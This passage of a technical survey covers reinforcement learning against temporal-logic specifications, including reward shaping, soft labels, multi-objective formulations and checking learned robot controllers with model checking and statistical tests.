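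The experiments began with Q-learning on grids. In one task, the agent had to follow a corridor of 7, 9 or 11 cells, and in others it had to visit zones in sequence or in a loop. DRL² learned faster than the three baselines, which were LCER, a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, and no exploration bonus. Its advantage grew with the length of the task. DRL² was then combined with SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, to train a robotic arm, a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a quadruped. The arm had to line up three cubes in one task, and HalfCheetah had to turn front flips indefinitely. These learning curves were noisier, but DRL² kept up with the better baselines on the simpler tasks and seemed to overtake them on the harder ones.

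Like CyclER without graded measures, DRL² gives a reward only when the automaton changes state, so it cannot help a robot that never completes a stage by chance.

### Softening the labels

A physics simulator can often calculate how a small change in a motor command would change the robot's later position. Algorithms can use these gradients to improve a policy without relying on random actions to find a better direction. A label breaks this calculation because it jumps from false to true, which makes the automaton's state and the reward jump too.

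Bozkurt and colleagues replace each jump with a smooth transition. If a proposition is true when g(s) > 0, they treat it as true with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g(s))).

The probability of a whole label is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, one per state. Suppose the automaton for the patrol robot is waiting for a with probability 1, and the robot's position makes a true with probability 0.5, c with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0. After the next transition, the automaton is in the trap with probability 0.1, waiting for b with probability 0.45 and still waiting for a with probability 0.45. ε-actions also become probabilities, and any probability the agent assigns to a non-existent ε-move leaves the automaton where it is. The reward and the discount follow the scheme with two discount factors, averaged over the automaton's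 states according to their probabilities, so every quantity has a gradient.

In their parking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes with a constant deceleration. It must stop between 10 and 20 metres away, or between 30 and 40, without touching the grass in between. The car stops after 50/d metres at deceleration d and would have to cross the grass to reach the farther range, so only decelerations between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeed. The ordinary return has a sharp step at each of these limits and slopes only slightly elsewhere. Softening rounds off the steps but leaves the slopes slight. The learner can still follow them because the simulator's gradients have less random variation than estimates from sampled runs.

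Softening can change the task, however. Suppose g is 10 minus the cart's speed in m/s. Even a stationary cart then breaks a 10 m/s speed limit with probability 0.000045 at each step. After 1,000 steps, 4.4 per cent of the probability is in the trap, and over an infinite run all of it ends up there. Bozkurt and colleagues reply that computers round the probability to exactly 0 or 1 far from the threshold. But in single precision, rounding to 1 requires a g of about 17, and this cart's g never exceeds 10. Scaling g up helps but flattens the gradient away from the threshold. The product formula causes another, smaller error. It treats propositions as independent, so it gives positive probability to being in two separate regions at once.

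The experiments covered the cart-pole system and three walking robots. Each method had five runs of 100 million simulator steps each. The walkers had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. SHAC and AHAC use the simulator's gradients, while PPO and SAC do not. The returns below estimate the probability of satisfying the specification.

| Robot | SHAC and AHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | one run failed completely | every run failed |
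| Hopper (one leg) | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | needed all 100 million steps | one run got stuck |
| Cheetah (two legs) | above 0.9 | settled on a weaker policy | got stuck |
| Ant (four legs) | near-optimal | settled on a weaker policy | settled on a weaker policy |

When the formulas were reduced to a single goal, all four algorithms achieved returns above 0.9 on every robot, which suggests the longer formulas caused the failures, not the robots. All four also received the softened reward, and softening made no difference to PPO and SAC, so the benefit comes from the gradients. The returns measure the softened task, and Bozkurt and colleagues do not report how often the policies satisfied the original formulas.

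### Which remedy to try

These methods address different problems, and Bagatella and colleagues point out that DRL² and LCER can be combined. The right choice depends mainly on where the robot gets stuck and which simulator and algorithm the designer has.

| Remedy | Most useful when | Requires | Risk to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCER | the agent reaches the right places in the wrong order, or takes ε-actions too early | an off-policy algorithm, or special handling | none with exact values |
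| CyclER | each acceptance takes many stages | complete runs and a list of paths | small with fixed payments, possibly large with graded ones |
| DRL² | there are many stages or easy ways to fail | counts of automaton transitions | idling can beat a risky success if γ = 1 |
| Soft labels | even a single stage needs precise movement | a differentiable simulator | depends on how steep the labels are |

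A designer who uses a shaped reward should also track the number of actual acceptances, since the shaped reward can rise even if the automaton never accepts.

### Policies for formulas they have not seen

All of these methods train a separate policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate instead train a single policy that takes the task as input. After training, a user can give it any formula over the same propositions.

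The policy never sees the formula itself. For the automaton's current state, a depth-first search finds the paths that lead to an accepting cycle, much as CyclER does. Each path then becomes a reach-avoid sequence. At every stage, one set holds the labels that take the automaton to the next state on the path, and another holds the labels that would take it anywhere else. Labels that leave the state unchanged appear in neither. For the patrol robot, the sequence is

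reach a, avoid c; reach b, avoid c; reach a, avoid c; …

Many formulas share such stages, so practice on one helps with others. The method has a training phase and a phase of use:

1. During training, the agent practises reach-avoid sequences and learns both a policy and a value function, which estimates how well it will do on a given sequence from a given state.
2. When a user supplies a formula, the software builds an LDBA and lists the sequences for its current state.
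3. The value function scores each sequence, and the agent follows the one with the highest score.
4. When the automaton changes state, the software lists and scores the sequences again.

The network has to process sequences of label sets. A DeepSets network, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs, turns each set into a vector. A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order, for a limited number of stages, and produces a single vector for the policy.

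The value function lets the agent plan ahead in ways that earlier methods often could not. If the task is to visit blue and then green, an agent that considers one stage at a time goes to the nearest blue region, even if another is much closer to green. If the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, the agent can choose yellow when blue surrounds green. According to Jackermeier and Abate, most earlier multi-task methods also could not handle tasks that never end. They report that their method is more likely to satisfy the specification and finds shorter solutions than existing methods in both discrete and continuous environments.

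The scores can still lead the agent to choose a worse option. Suppose a user will accept any of three outcomes: a followed by d, b followed by e, or f alone. One lever takes the robot to a or b with equal probability, and the robot can finish the task from either, so the lever always leads to success. A separate route reaches f with probability 0.6. But in the sequence that starts with a, b is a label to avoid because it leads to a different automaton state, and a is likewise a label to avoid in the sequence that starts with b. Each of these sequences therefore scores about 0.5, ignoring discounting, and the agent chooses f.

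Jackermeier and Abate also discount every step by the same factor, because they want the agent to finish quickly. They accept that the best policy for this objective may not have the highest satisfaction probability. In the earlier example of two routes to a goal, such an agent would take the five-step route that succeeds half the time.

Their method also works when discounting occurs only at acceptances, and they extend the bound of Voloshin and colleagues to that case. The bound applies to the average over formulas in a chosen distribution. If a formula makes up 1 per cent of that distribution, the policy can fail it completely while the average falls by only 0.01. A user who relies on one formula therefore has to test the policy on that formula.

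## Adding a secondary reward without giving up the specification

Many policies can satisfy a formula equally well. A patrol robot that walks straight back and forth satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1. So does one that wanders at random over the safe cells, although it needs far more time and energy for each round. The designer may therefore want, as a second goal, to minimize energy or time among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability.

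The result depends on how the designer combines the two goals. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. The agent either decides in advance to flip both coins up to four times or sets both to heads. One formula requires that the first coin never show heads, and the other requires that the second coin show heads at some point.

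| How the goals are combined | Best choice | First formula holds | Second formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first formula ranks higher | no flips | 1 | 0 |
| the second formula ranks higher | set both to heads | 0 | 1 |
| equal weights | four flips | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| the first must hold with probability at least 0.8 | two flips in 43% of runs, three in the rest | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The first two rows use a lexicographic order, which compares policies by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. A single flip would raise the second probability from 0 to 0.25 and lower the first by only 0.08, but an order that ranks the first formula highest still rejects this change. A weighted sum accepts any loss that brings a large enough gain elsewhere, and a constraint accepts losses up to a fixed limit.

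### How large the weight must be

A standard learning algorithm maximises a single number, so even a ranking usually ends up as a weight. Let the agent maximise fP + R, where P is the satisfaction probability, R is the secondary return and f is the weight. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns 2, while policy B satisfies it with probability 0.9 and earns 8. The agent chooses A only if

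f + 2 > 0.9f + 8,

which means that f must exceed 60. If B satisfied the formula with probability 0.99, f would have to exceed 600. In general, f must exceed the difference in return divided by the gap in probability, and a model-free learner knows neither in advance.

A designer who can tolerate a small loss of satisfaction probability doesn't need to know the gap. If no two policies differ by more than d in return, a weight of f = d/0.05 limits the loss to 0.05, because the penalty for a larger loss would exceed any possible gain in return. For A and B, this gives f = 120. But very large weights make learning harder. At f = 600, an error of 0.01 in the estimated satisfaction probability outweighs a difference of 5 in return.

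Shah and colleagues use such a weight to train neural networks on a second reward together with CyclER. They prove that any weight above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)) is large enough, where R_max and R_min bound the secondary reward per step and ε is the gap between the best policies and all others in discounted reward for acceptance. With secondary rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and γ_B = 0.99, lasting success earns a discounted reward of about 100. A gap of 0.1 in the probability of lasting success then makes ε about 10, so a weight above about 10 is enough.

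Such a gap may not exist if policies can be random. A policy that picks B once in a thousand runs is almost as good as A at satisfying the formula. This is harmless here because the policy also gains only a thousandth of B's extra return. Shah and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. In practice, they tune the weight, and suggest raising it until the policy earns the desired reward for the formula. The restraining bolt also adds its reward to the agent's own, so it needs a suitable weight too.

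### Postponing the task

Even a perfect ranking has a problem with Büchi conditions. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* gives an example in which the agent chooses a letter, a or b, at every step. It must choose b infinitely often, and it earns a secondary reward of 1 for each a. With a discount factor of 0.99, the secondary return can approach 100 but never reach it:

| Behaviour | Secondary return | Satisfies GF b |
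|---|---|---|
| b from the start | 0 | yes |
| a for 100 steps, then b forever | 63.4 | yes |
| a for 459 steps, then b forever | 99.0 | yes |
| a forever | 100 | no |

For every policy that satisfies the formula, another one waits longer and earns more, so no optimal policy exists.

If the secondary reward is a long-run average, an optimal policy exists in this example but needs unbounded memory. The agent can choose b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a at all other steps. Its average is then 1, and it still chooses b infinitely often. An agent with finite memory that satisfies the formula must choose b at a positive average rate, which keeps its average below 1.

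The patrol robot can exploit this too. Suppose each move uses one unit of energy and resting uses none. A round takes ten moves on average, so a robot that rests for 990 steps after each round uses 0.01 units per step, and one that rests longer uses less. If the designer cares how often the robot patrols, they have to add a deadline to the formula or penalize time as well as energy.

### Several formulas in order of priority

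*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks several formulas by importance. A learner that estimated each satisfaction probability with the ζ reward and compared the estimates in order of priority could choose the wrong policy. Each estimate can be too high by up to (1 − ζ)E, where E is the largest expected number of acceptances before a run settles. If two policies are equally likely to satisfy the first formula but their estimates are 0.801 and 0.803, a strict comparison picks the second policy however badly it does on the other formulas.

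They therefore weight the formulas, giving the last one weight 1 and each earlier one at least 1 + 1/p_min times the weight of the next. p_min is the smallest nonzero difference between any two deterministic memoryless policies in the probability of satisfying any one formula. For three formulas and p_min = 0.1, the weights are 121, 11 and 1. A drop of 0.1 in the probability of satisfying the first formula then lowers the weighted sum by 12.1, while the other two formulas can raise it by at most 12. The weighted errors must also stay small. In this example, (1 − ζ)E must be below 0.1/133, so ζ must exceed about 0.99975 if E is 3.

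The formulas' automata may accept at different times, so the software runs them all together and keeps one bit for each, which it sets to 1 when that automaton accepts. The agent also has an extra action, "cash in". With probability 1 − ζ, this action ends the run and gives a reward equal to the total weight of the bits that are 1. Otherwise the bits return to 0 and the run continues. Suppose a robot's first formula is GF a, with weight 11, and its second is GF b, with weight 1. If the robot can keep visiting both places forever, it does best to wait until both bits are set and then cash in for a reward of 12. If it cannot reach b, it cashes in after each visit to a for a reward of 11. The software cashes in automatically when every bit would be 1, since waiting longer could not increase the reward.

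One test used a 4 × 7 grid on which each command moves the robot one or two cells with equal probability, if there is room. The robot should keep visiting fields 1 and 2 or keep visiting fields 3 and 4, avoid dangerous fields, and visit a charging field at least once. The best policy depends on the priorities.

| Priorities | Keeps visiting | Avoids danger | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| visits, then danger, then charging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
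| danger, then visits, then charging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| visits, then danger and charging with equal weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the robot charges exactly when it has already entered danger. The trip to the charger is risky, so the ranking rules it out before then. Once the robot has entered danger, the second formula is already violated, and the robot can take any further risk without making that result worse. A designer who also wants to discourage later entries into danger has to include that in the formula.

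Q-learning found policies with the expected probabilities in the first two cases. Each of the nine runs took less than four minutes, including those on the spread of a computer virus and a drone mission with 732,672 product states. Hahn and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand and used a factor of 10 or 20 between successive formulas in all the ranked tests. The satisfaction probabilities they report for these tests are all multiples of 0.25, so the experiments provide little evidence about formulas whose probabilities differ only slightly between policies.

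### Reward machines with an acceptance condition

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* combines one Büchi condition with an ordinary discounted reward. An ω-regular reward machine is a reward machine in which some transitions are also accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then maximise the discounted return.

In the paper's main example, a robot patrols four corner rooms of an office, and a loose electrical wire blocks the corridor between two of them. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, but trying disables the robot with probability 1/5. As in the earlier choice between two routes, a reward for each completed round favours the risky option, here because fixing the wire shortens later rounds. Marking the end of a round as accepting makes the safe route the correct choice.

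If the MDP is known, two linear programs are enough. The first computes the best satisfaction probability from every state, and the software then removes every action that would lower it. The second maximises the discounted return with the remaining actions. In the example with two letters, the first step removes nothing and the second gives a policy that chooses *a* forever. The agent can follow that policy for a long time and then switch to one that satisfies the formula.

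The learning method builds the switch into the product, which now has two copies:

1. In the first copy, the agent earns only the secondary reward. After each step, the software moves it to the second copy with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor of the secondary reward. (The paper's formal definition swaps λ and 1 − λ, but its explanation has them in the right order.)
2. In the second copy, the agent earns no secondary reward. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and pays f.

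The probability of remaining in the first copy is multiplied by λ at each step, so the expected secondary reward equals the discounted return. With λ = 0.99, the agent can choose a throughout the first copy and b throughout the second, for an expected total of 100 + f. The agent cannot delay the switch to the second copy, which may come after any step, so an action that lowers the best achievable satisfaction probability immediately risks losing part of f.

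The theorem guarantees that, for any desired precision and any large enough f, the optimal value is within that precision of f times the best satisfaction probability plus the best secondary return, for every ζ sufficiently close to 1. The designer has to choose f before ζ because the error from ζ grows with f. At f = 100, if failing runs accept three times on average, limiting the error to 0.5 requires ζ of at least about 0.9983.

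A suitable f exists, but the proof's formula for it can give too small a value. The formula sets f to 1 + d/(λδ), where d is the largest difference in discounted return and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability, both measured from the start. Suppose that after 100 steps the agent can collect a single reward of 10 by lowering the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.9. At λ = 0.99, d is only 3.7 and the formula gives about 38. But an agent that reaches this choice in the first copy compares 10 with 0.1f, so f has to exceed 100. The paper also mentions a cruder bound for d, the largest reward divided by 1 − λ, which makes f large enough in this example.

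After training, the agent follows its policy for the first copy for a fixed number of steps and then switches permanently. With λ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, switching after 459 steps loses less than 1 unit of return. The agent ignores the secondary reward after the switch, so the method suits secondary rewards that matter early on but does little to reduce the energy a robot uses over years of patrolling.

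Postponement also weakens one of the paper's suggested uses. An agent in a boat-racing game had learned to collect points from targets, and the paper proposes also requiring it to eventually finish the race. A nearly optimal agent could still circle among the targets for hundreds of steps before finishing.

The experiments covered nine small problems with 6 to 1,254 product states. Q-learning took 0.3 to 165 seconds, with f between 10 and 500, and the learned values matched those from the linear programs. In the three office problems, the learner started with high estimates to encourage exploration, and a discount factor of 0.999 let those estimates shrink over time.

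### Minimising a running cost

For costs that continue forever, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for the cheapest policy among those with the highest satisfaction probability. They add the cost before the run settles to a multiple of the average cost per step afterwards, and count both only on runs that satisfy the formula. Their method makes three assumptions:

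- A simulator can sample the outcome of any action in any state, without having to get there first.
- The designer knows a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.
- Every action in the environment has a positive cost, so the agent cannot loop for free.

The algorithm uses the lower bound to find the accepting end components, then searches each one for a policy with nearly minimal average cost. It then plans a low-cost route to the components and joins the two parts.

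The policy with the lowest average cost inside a component may never visit an accepting state. In one example, a two-step loop has a cost of 4 per step but misses the accepting state, while a detour through that state takes three steps and has a total cost of 18. The algorithm solves this by adding a small probability of random permitted actions. If the agent takes the detour once in every 100 loops, it satisfies the formula with probability 1 at an average cost of about 4.03 per step. Rarer detours bring the average closer to 4, but here too, no memoryless policy that satisfies the formula reaches the limit.

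For the route, the algorithm caps the cost of getting stuck. The cap is a bound on the ordinary cost, divided by the permitted loss in satisfaction probability, which is the same calculation as the weight of d/0.05 above. With enough samples, the final policy is within the chosen errors of both the best satisfaction probability and the lowest cost, except with a small chosen probability. Halving the permitted loss in satisfaction probability can multiply the required samples by 16, and halving the permitted cost error multiplies them by about four.

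In a Pacman game, the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost. In theory, the algorithm needed about 350 samples of each state-action pair just to find the end components, but it had a good policy after 11 samples of each. It learned faster than the Q-learning method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, with or without extra cost shaping, but it had the advantage of sampling any state directly, which ordinary episodes do not allow. Voloshin and colleagues warn that their policy can take exponentially long to complete one round of a recurring task. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or using costs that favour quick acceptance.

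Kazemi and colleagues give an absolute liveness specification priority over a long-run average reward, for an agent that learns without resets. Their approach doesn't need a simulator with access to every state, but it has the same limits as their method for a single formula.

### Constraints on the satisfaction probability

A ranking cannot express a requirement that allows some risk. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) maximises the probability of one formula while keeping that of another above a threshold. In its first example, the agent should reach a target and avoid an unsafe state. Action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Action b leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.4 but has the higher probability of satisfying the combined formula F target ∧ G ¬unsafe. An agent that maximises this probability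 always takes b. If safety must hold with probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes b in a quarter of runs, so it reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

Such a policy may have to make its random choice once and remember it. Suppose the agent can keep returning to the same state, choosing each time whether to see a star. It should maximise the probability of seeing stars infinitely often, but on at least 90 per cent of runs the stars must eventually stop. A memoryless policy that chooses the star with any positive probability sees it infinitely often on almost every run, which breaks the constraint. The only permitted memoryless policies therefore never choose the star, so they never satisfy the objective. A policy that makes one random choice at the start, then sees stars forever on 10 per cent of runs and never on the rest, satisfies both requirements.

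Wagner and colleagues prove that a mixture of two memoryless policies on the product is always enough, and that one policy is enough if the constraint must hold with probability 1. A mixture can reach a 90 per cent safety level by being perfectly safe on most runs and taking a large risk on the others.

Each constrained discounted problem has a memoryless solution, so solving a series of them with γ approaching 1 need not lead to an optimal policy, which may require the mixture. Wagner and colleagues instead estimate the transition probabilities from samples and solve a linear program for the estimated model. The constraint violation and the shortfall in the objective both tend to 0 as the number of samples grows, but there is no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

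The translation also extends to limit-average reward. Using a separate reward machine for each formula fails because each machine rewards only its own chosen loops, so a run that satisfies both formulas may earn nothing from one of them. Instead, the agent uses an extra action to declare which end component it will stay in, and both machines reward it according to that choice.

### Matching the formulation to the requirement

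A ranking suits a specification that the designer would not trade for any amount of secondary reward. If the designer would accept a loss of 0.001 in satisfaction probability to halve the energy bill, a weight or a threshold represents the requirement more accurately and is easier to learn.

| Requirement | Formulation | Method | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| several formulas, some more important | ranking | Hahn and colleagues | weights and ζ |
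| one formula, and a reward that matters mostly early on | ranking with a discounted reward | *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* | λ, f and ζ |
| one formula, and a cost that continues forever | ranking with an average cost | Voloshin and colleagues | a simulator and a bound on the transition probabilities |
| the same, without resets | ranking with an average reward | Kazemi and colleagues | a communicating MDP and an absolute liveness formula |
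| a known exchange rate between goals | weighted sum | Hahn and colleagues for formulas, Shah and colleagues for a reward and neural networks | the exchange rate |
| a fixed level of acceptable risk | constraint | Wagner and colleagues | the threshold, and enough data to estimate the model |

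## Checking the policy that was learned

Training produces a policy and an estimate of its return, but the return can be high even if the policy never satisfies the formula. The earlier policy that accepts three times and then fails is an example. Shao and Kwiatkowska complain that earlier experiments judged policies by their values or rewards, which makes the parameters hard to tune.

Returns collected during training can also make a good policy look bad, because the learner is still exploring. Suppose the patrol robot has learned a perfect round but picks a random command one time in ten. Each command it gives in the gap at (2,2) then takes it into c with probability 0.04, so it almost surely fails eventually. With exploration switched off, the same policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.

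Return is better evidence of satisfaction when the task ends and the agent receives an undiscounted reward only at termination. With a discount factor γ and a time limit of H steps, Adalat and colleagues prove that the return lies between γᴴ times the satisfaction probability and the satisfaction probability. For γ = 0.99 and H = 200, γᴴ is 0.13. A return of 0.13 could therefore come from a policy that always succeeds at the last step or from one that succeeds immediately in 13 per cent of episodes. To keep the return within 0.05 of the satisfaction probability for the same H, γ must be at least 0.99974.

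### The controller

The designer has to check the policy together with its automaton, because the policy needs the automaton's state to choose a command. The two form a finite-memory controller, which works like this:

1. Start the automaton in its start state q₀.
2. Look up the policy's action for the current pair (s, q).
3. If it is an ε-action, change q, leave the robot where it is, and return to step 2.
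4. Otherwise, update q with the label of s, send the command to the robot, and return to step 2 when the robot has moved.

The controller must include everything that influenced the policy's choices in training. If the policy's input included a record of visited accepting sets, the controller must keep that record. If the learner broke ties at random, the controller must do the same. The controller doesn't need the counter that Shao and Kwiatkowska use for their rewards, because their policy doesn't depend on it.

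### The induced Markov chain

A designer who has a complete model of the environment can compute the satisfaction probability directly. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the product MDP becomes a Markov chain. Its runs almost surely settle in a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), a set of states that the run cannot leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The calculation has four steps:

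1. Start from (s₀, q₀) and list every product state that the controller can reach, with the transition probabilities.
2. Find the BSCCs with a graph search.
3. Mark each BSCC that contains an accepting state or transition. For a Rabin automaton, mark those that contain green states and no red states of the same pair.
4. Set x = 1 in the marked BSCCs and x = 0 in the others. For every other state, x is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. Solving these equations gives the satisfaction probability as the value of x at the start.

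Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, give the example of a gambler who has 5 units, makes fair bets and wants to reach 7. She fails if she goes broke or drops to 1 unit twice. The learned strategy never lets her drop to 1 unit. One such strategy bets 2 units when she has 5, 3 when she has 3, and 1 when she has 6. The equations are

x(5) = 1/2 + x(3)/2, x(3) = x(6)/2, x(6) = 1/2 + x(5)/2,

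which give x(5) = 5/7, the probability that Hahn and colleagues report. No strategy can do better, because fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5, and a higher chance of reaching 7 would raise it.

A single wrong entry can make a policy fail the specification. If the policy sends the patrol robot west from (2,2) while it waits for b, the robot moves back and forth between (1,2) and (2,2) forever. The two corresponding product states form a BSCC without an accepting transition, so the satisfaction probability is 0.

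This calculation can underestimate the probability that the policy satisfies the formula if the automaton is nondeterministic. In the earlier example of FG a ∨ FG b, an agent that takes ε₂ too early produces a word that satisfies the formula, but its product run ends in the trap. The designer can find the true probability by running a deterministic automaton for the formula, such as a Rabin automaton, alongside the controller. If this probability is higher than the first, the difference comes from runs that satisfy the formula but that the product rejects because of the agent's choice of ε-actions.

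### Model checkers in the training loop

Shao and Kwiatkowska run this check throughout training. Every 10,000 steps, their Python code writes the induced chain in PRISM's input language and calls PRISM to check it against the LTL formula. The gate task trains for 4 million steps, so each run includes 400 checks. The resulting curves show satisfaction probability instead of return, so readers can compare reward schemes directly.

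They print the chain for the best policy on the gate task. It has 120 combinations of cell and automaton state, of which only 15 are reachable from the start. Two bottom strongly connected components are reachable, one at the accepting cell and one in the trap, and the robot reaches the accepting one with probability 0.8.

In this chain, an ε-action takes a step of its own, so the label of the robot's cell appears twice in a row. The repetition doesn't affect the three tasks, but it can change the truth of formulas that use "next", such as X a. For those formulas, a designer should merge each ε-action with the move that follows it.

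The computed probability also depends on how the model checker solves the equations. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recall in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) that the usual stopping rule for value iteration can give arbitrarily wrong results. For a small chain, an exact linear solver avoids this problem.

After learning, Mungojerrie builds the Markov chain induced by the policy and checks it with its own model checker. It can also compute the highest probability with which any strategy can satisfy the specification, so the designer can tell whether a result of 0.82 is poor or the best possible.

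Hahn and colleagues use it to compare two automata for FG x ∨ GF y on a model with 108 decision nodes, in which early labels are misleading. After 2,000 episodes, one automaton reliably led to a satisfaction probability of 1, while the other, which encourages the agent to commit too soon, usually led to 0.5.

### Testing tasks that end

If the designer has only a simulator, the alternative is to run the controller many times and count successes. For an LTLf formula, every finished episode gives a definite answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of successes is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

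n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent episodes. For an error of 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 4,600. The number doesn't depend on the size of the environment.

Budde and colleagues advise against this formula because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. It requires at most 9,701 runs instead of 18,445 for an error of 0.01, and about 2,450 for an error of 0.02.

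Budde and colleagues also warn against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. If all 1,000 test episodes succeed, that interval has zero width, which implies that failure is impossible. Clopper–Pearson gives a lower limit of 0.996 on the success probability, and Hoeffding gives 0.957. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is also invalid, because a lucky streak can make it narrow too early. Of ten existing tools that set the number of runs automatically, they found only two that used a sound method by default.

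Adalat and colleagues consider games in which each agent has an LTLf formula and a required probability of satisfying it. After training, they fix all agents' policies and run new episodes, because episodes that influenced the choice of policy would bias the result. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to compute a confidence interval for each agent's satisfaction probability. The test certifies the requirement if the whole interval lies above the required probability, and is inconclusive if the required probability lies inside the interval.

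One can certify m agents at once by dividing the permitted error probability by m. With 1,000 episodes and three agents, this widens the margin only from 0.043 to 0.049. The same episodes can be used to check every formula.

Their experiments trained each method five times and tested each result on 1,000 new episodes. The table shows two of the eight tasks.

| Task | Required | Observed | 95% interval | Result |
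|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect a coin of one's own colour first | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.460 to 0.546 | above the requirement |
| collect an apple and never get zapped | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.774 to 0.860 | inconclusive |

If the observed share in the second task stayed at 0.817, about 6,400 episodes would settle the question. However, the intervals in the table are averages over five separately trained sets of policies, while the theorem covers one fixed set. The average could exceed the requirement even if one set falls short, so a designer should certify the policies that will be deployed.

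### Why the same test fails for endless tasks

If the patrol robot enters c with probability 0.001 in each round, it eventually fails with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0. It still passes about 90 per cent of tests that last 100 rounds.

| Rounds per test | Passes if 1 round in 1,000 fails | Passes if 1 round in 1,000,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.9% |
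| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 99.0% |
| endless | 0% | 0% |

More tests of the same length don't help, because they only measure the probability of surviving 100 rounds more precisely, and the formula covers all rounds. Longer tests reveal the first robot's failure, but 4,600 tests of 100 rounds have a 63 per cent chance of showing no failure by the second robot.

Finite tests can also make a policy look worse than it is. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) describes a chain in which half the runs seem stuck in a pair of states outside the goal. If either state had an exit to the goal, however unlikely, the probability of success would be 1 instead of 0.5.

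With a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities, finite simulations can be used to judge whether the runs of a finite chain are accepting, with a bounded probability of error. Daca and colleagues wait until each run appears to have settled in a set of states. If a state in that set had a transition out of the set, the probability that the run would not take it in k visits to that state would be at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. Once the run has visited every state in the set often enough to make this probability small, the software stops the run and checks whether the set is accepting.

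A run can appear to settle several times before it really does, so the required number of visits rises with each new candidate set. For the ith candidate and a total error probability of δ per run, it is

k = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min)).

For δ = 0.001, the patrol robot with p_min = 0.2 needs 35 visits to each state of the first candidate set, and each later set needs about three more visits per state than the one before. If p_min were 0.001, the first set would need about 7,600 visits per state. The errors shift the estimated satisfaction probability by at most δ, so the designer can use the same statistics as for finite traces.

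The method's speed depends on how quickly runs settle. In tests of simple reachability, it took 31 seconds on a protocol model with more than 10¹⁵ states, where ordinary model checking timed out. But it timed out on an artificial chain of 39 states that ordinary model checking solved in 2 seconds.

Other knowledge, such as a map of which transitions are possible, can replace p_min. Many simulation tools instead assume that every run ends in a single state that it never leaves. Budde and colleagues find that this assumption holds for most verification models, but a successful patrol robot eventually stays within a set of ten product states.

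None of this works directly in a continuous simulator, where a robot may never return to exactly the same state. The designer can instead prove that the controller can never leave a safe region from which it always accepts again, or test a finite claim, such as that the robot will complete the 10,000 rounds of its working life without a failure. If rounds are independent and equally risky, a 99 per cent chance of that requires a failure rate of at most about one round in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million test rounds without a failure.

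### Finding the fault

Some faults are in the software around the learner. With the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues or of Shao and Kwiatkowska, no run can have a return above 1, so a learned value above 1 must be an error. Adding up the rewards of whole runs shows the source of the error. If any run's total exceeds 1, the reward or discount code is wrong. If none does, the learner's estimates are too high.

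Label timing is another common source of error. Shao and Kwiatkowska's automaton reads a state's label when the agent leaves that state, while Adalat and colleagues' automaton reads it when the agent arrives. Mixing the two conventions can put the controller in situations it never encountered in training. For example, the patrol robot is in a's cell while still waiting for a in every round if labels are read on departure, but never if they are read on arrival.

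| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values above 1 | rewards and discounts don't match, or initial estimates were too high | add up the discounted rewards of whole runs |
| The agent never takes an ε-action | the software doesn't offer it, or early commitments ended in the trap and lowered its value | force the ε-action where it is correct and see whether the automaton then accepts |
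| Return rises while satisfaction falls | failing runs collect more reward than successful ones, through frequent acceptances or shaping | compute both for saved policies, then retrain without shaping and with γ_B and γ closer to 1 |
| Episodes that end in c count as successes | the automaton reads labels one step late and misses the last one | run a one-move episode into c and compare the automaton's state with a hand calculation |
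| The formula holds more often than the product accepts | the agent takes ε-actions too early or chooses the wrong one | compare the product's result with that of a deterministic automaton |
| The pass rate falls as tests get longer | each round has a small chance of failure | compare tests of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds |
| The policy does well in training but fails as a controller | the controller lacks some memory or breaks ties differently | replay a training run and compare the inputs and actions at every step |
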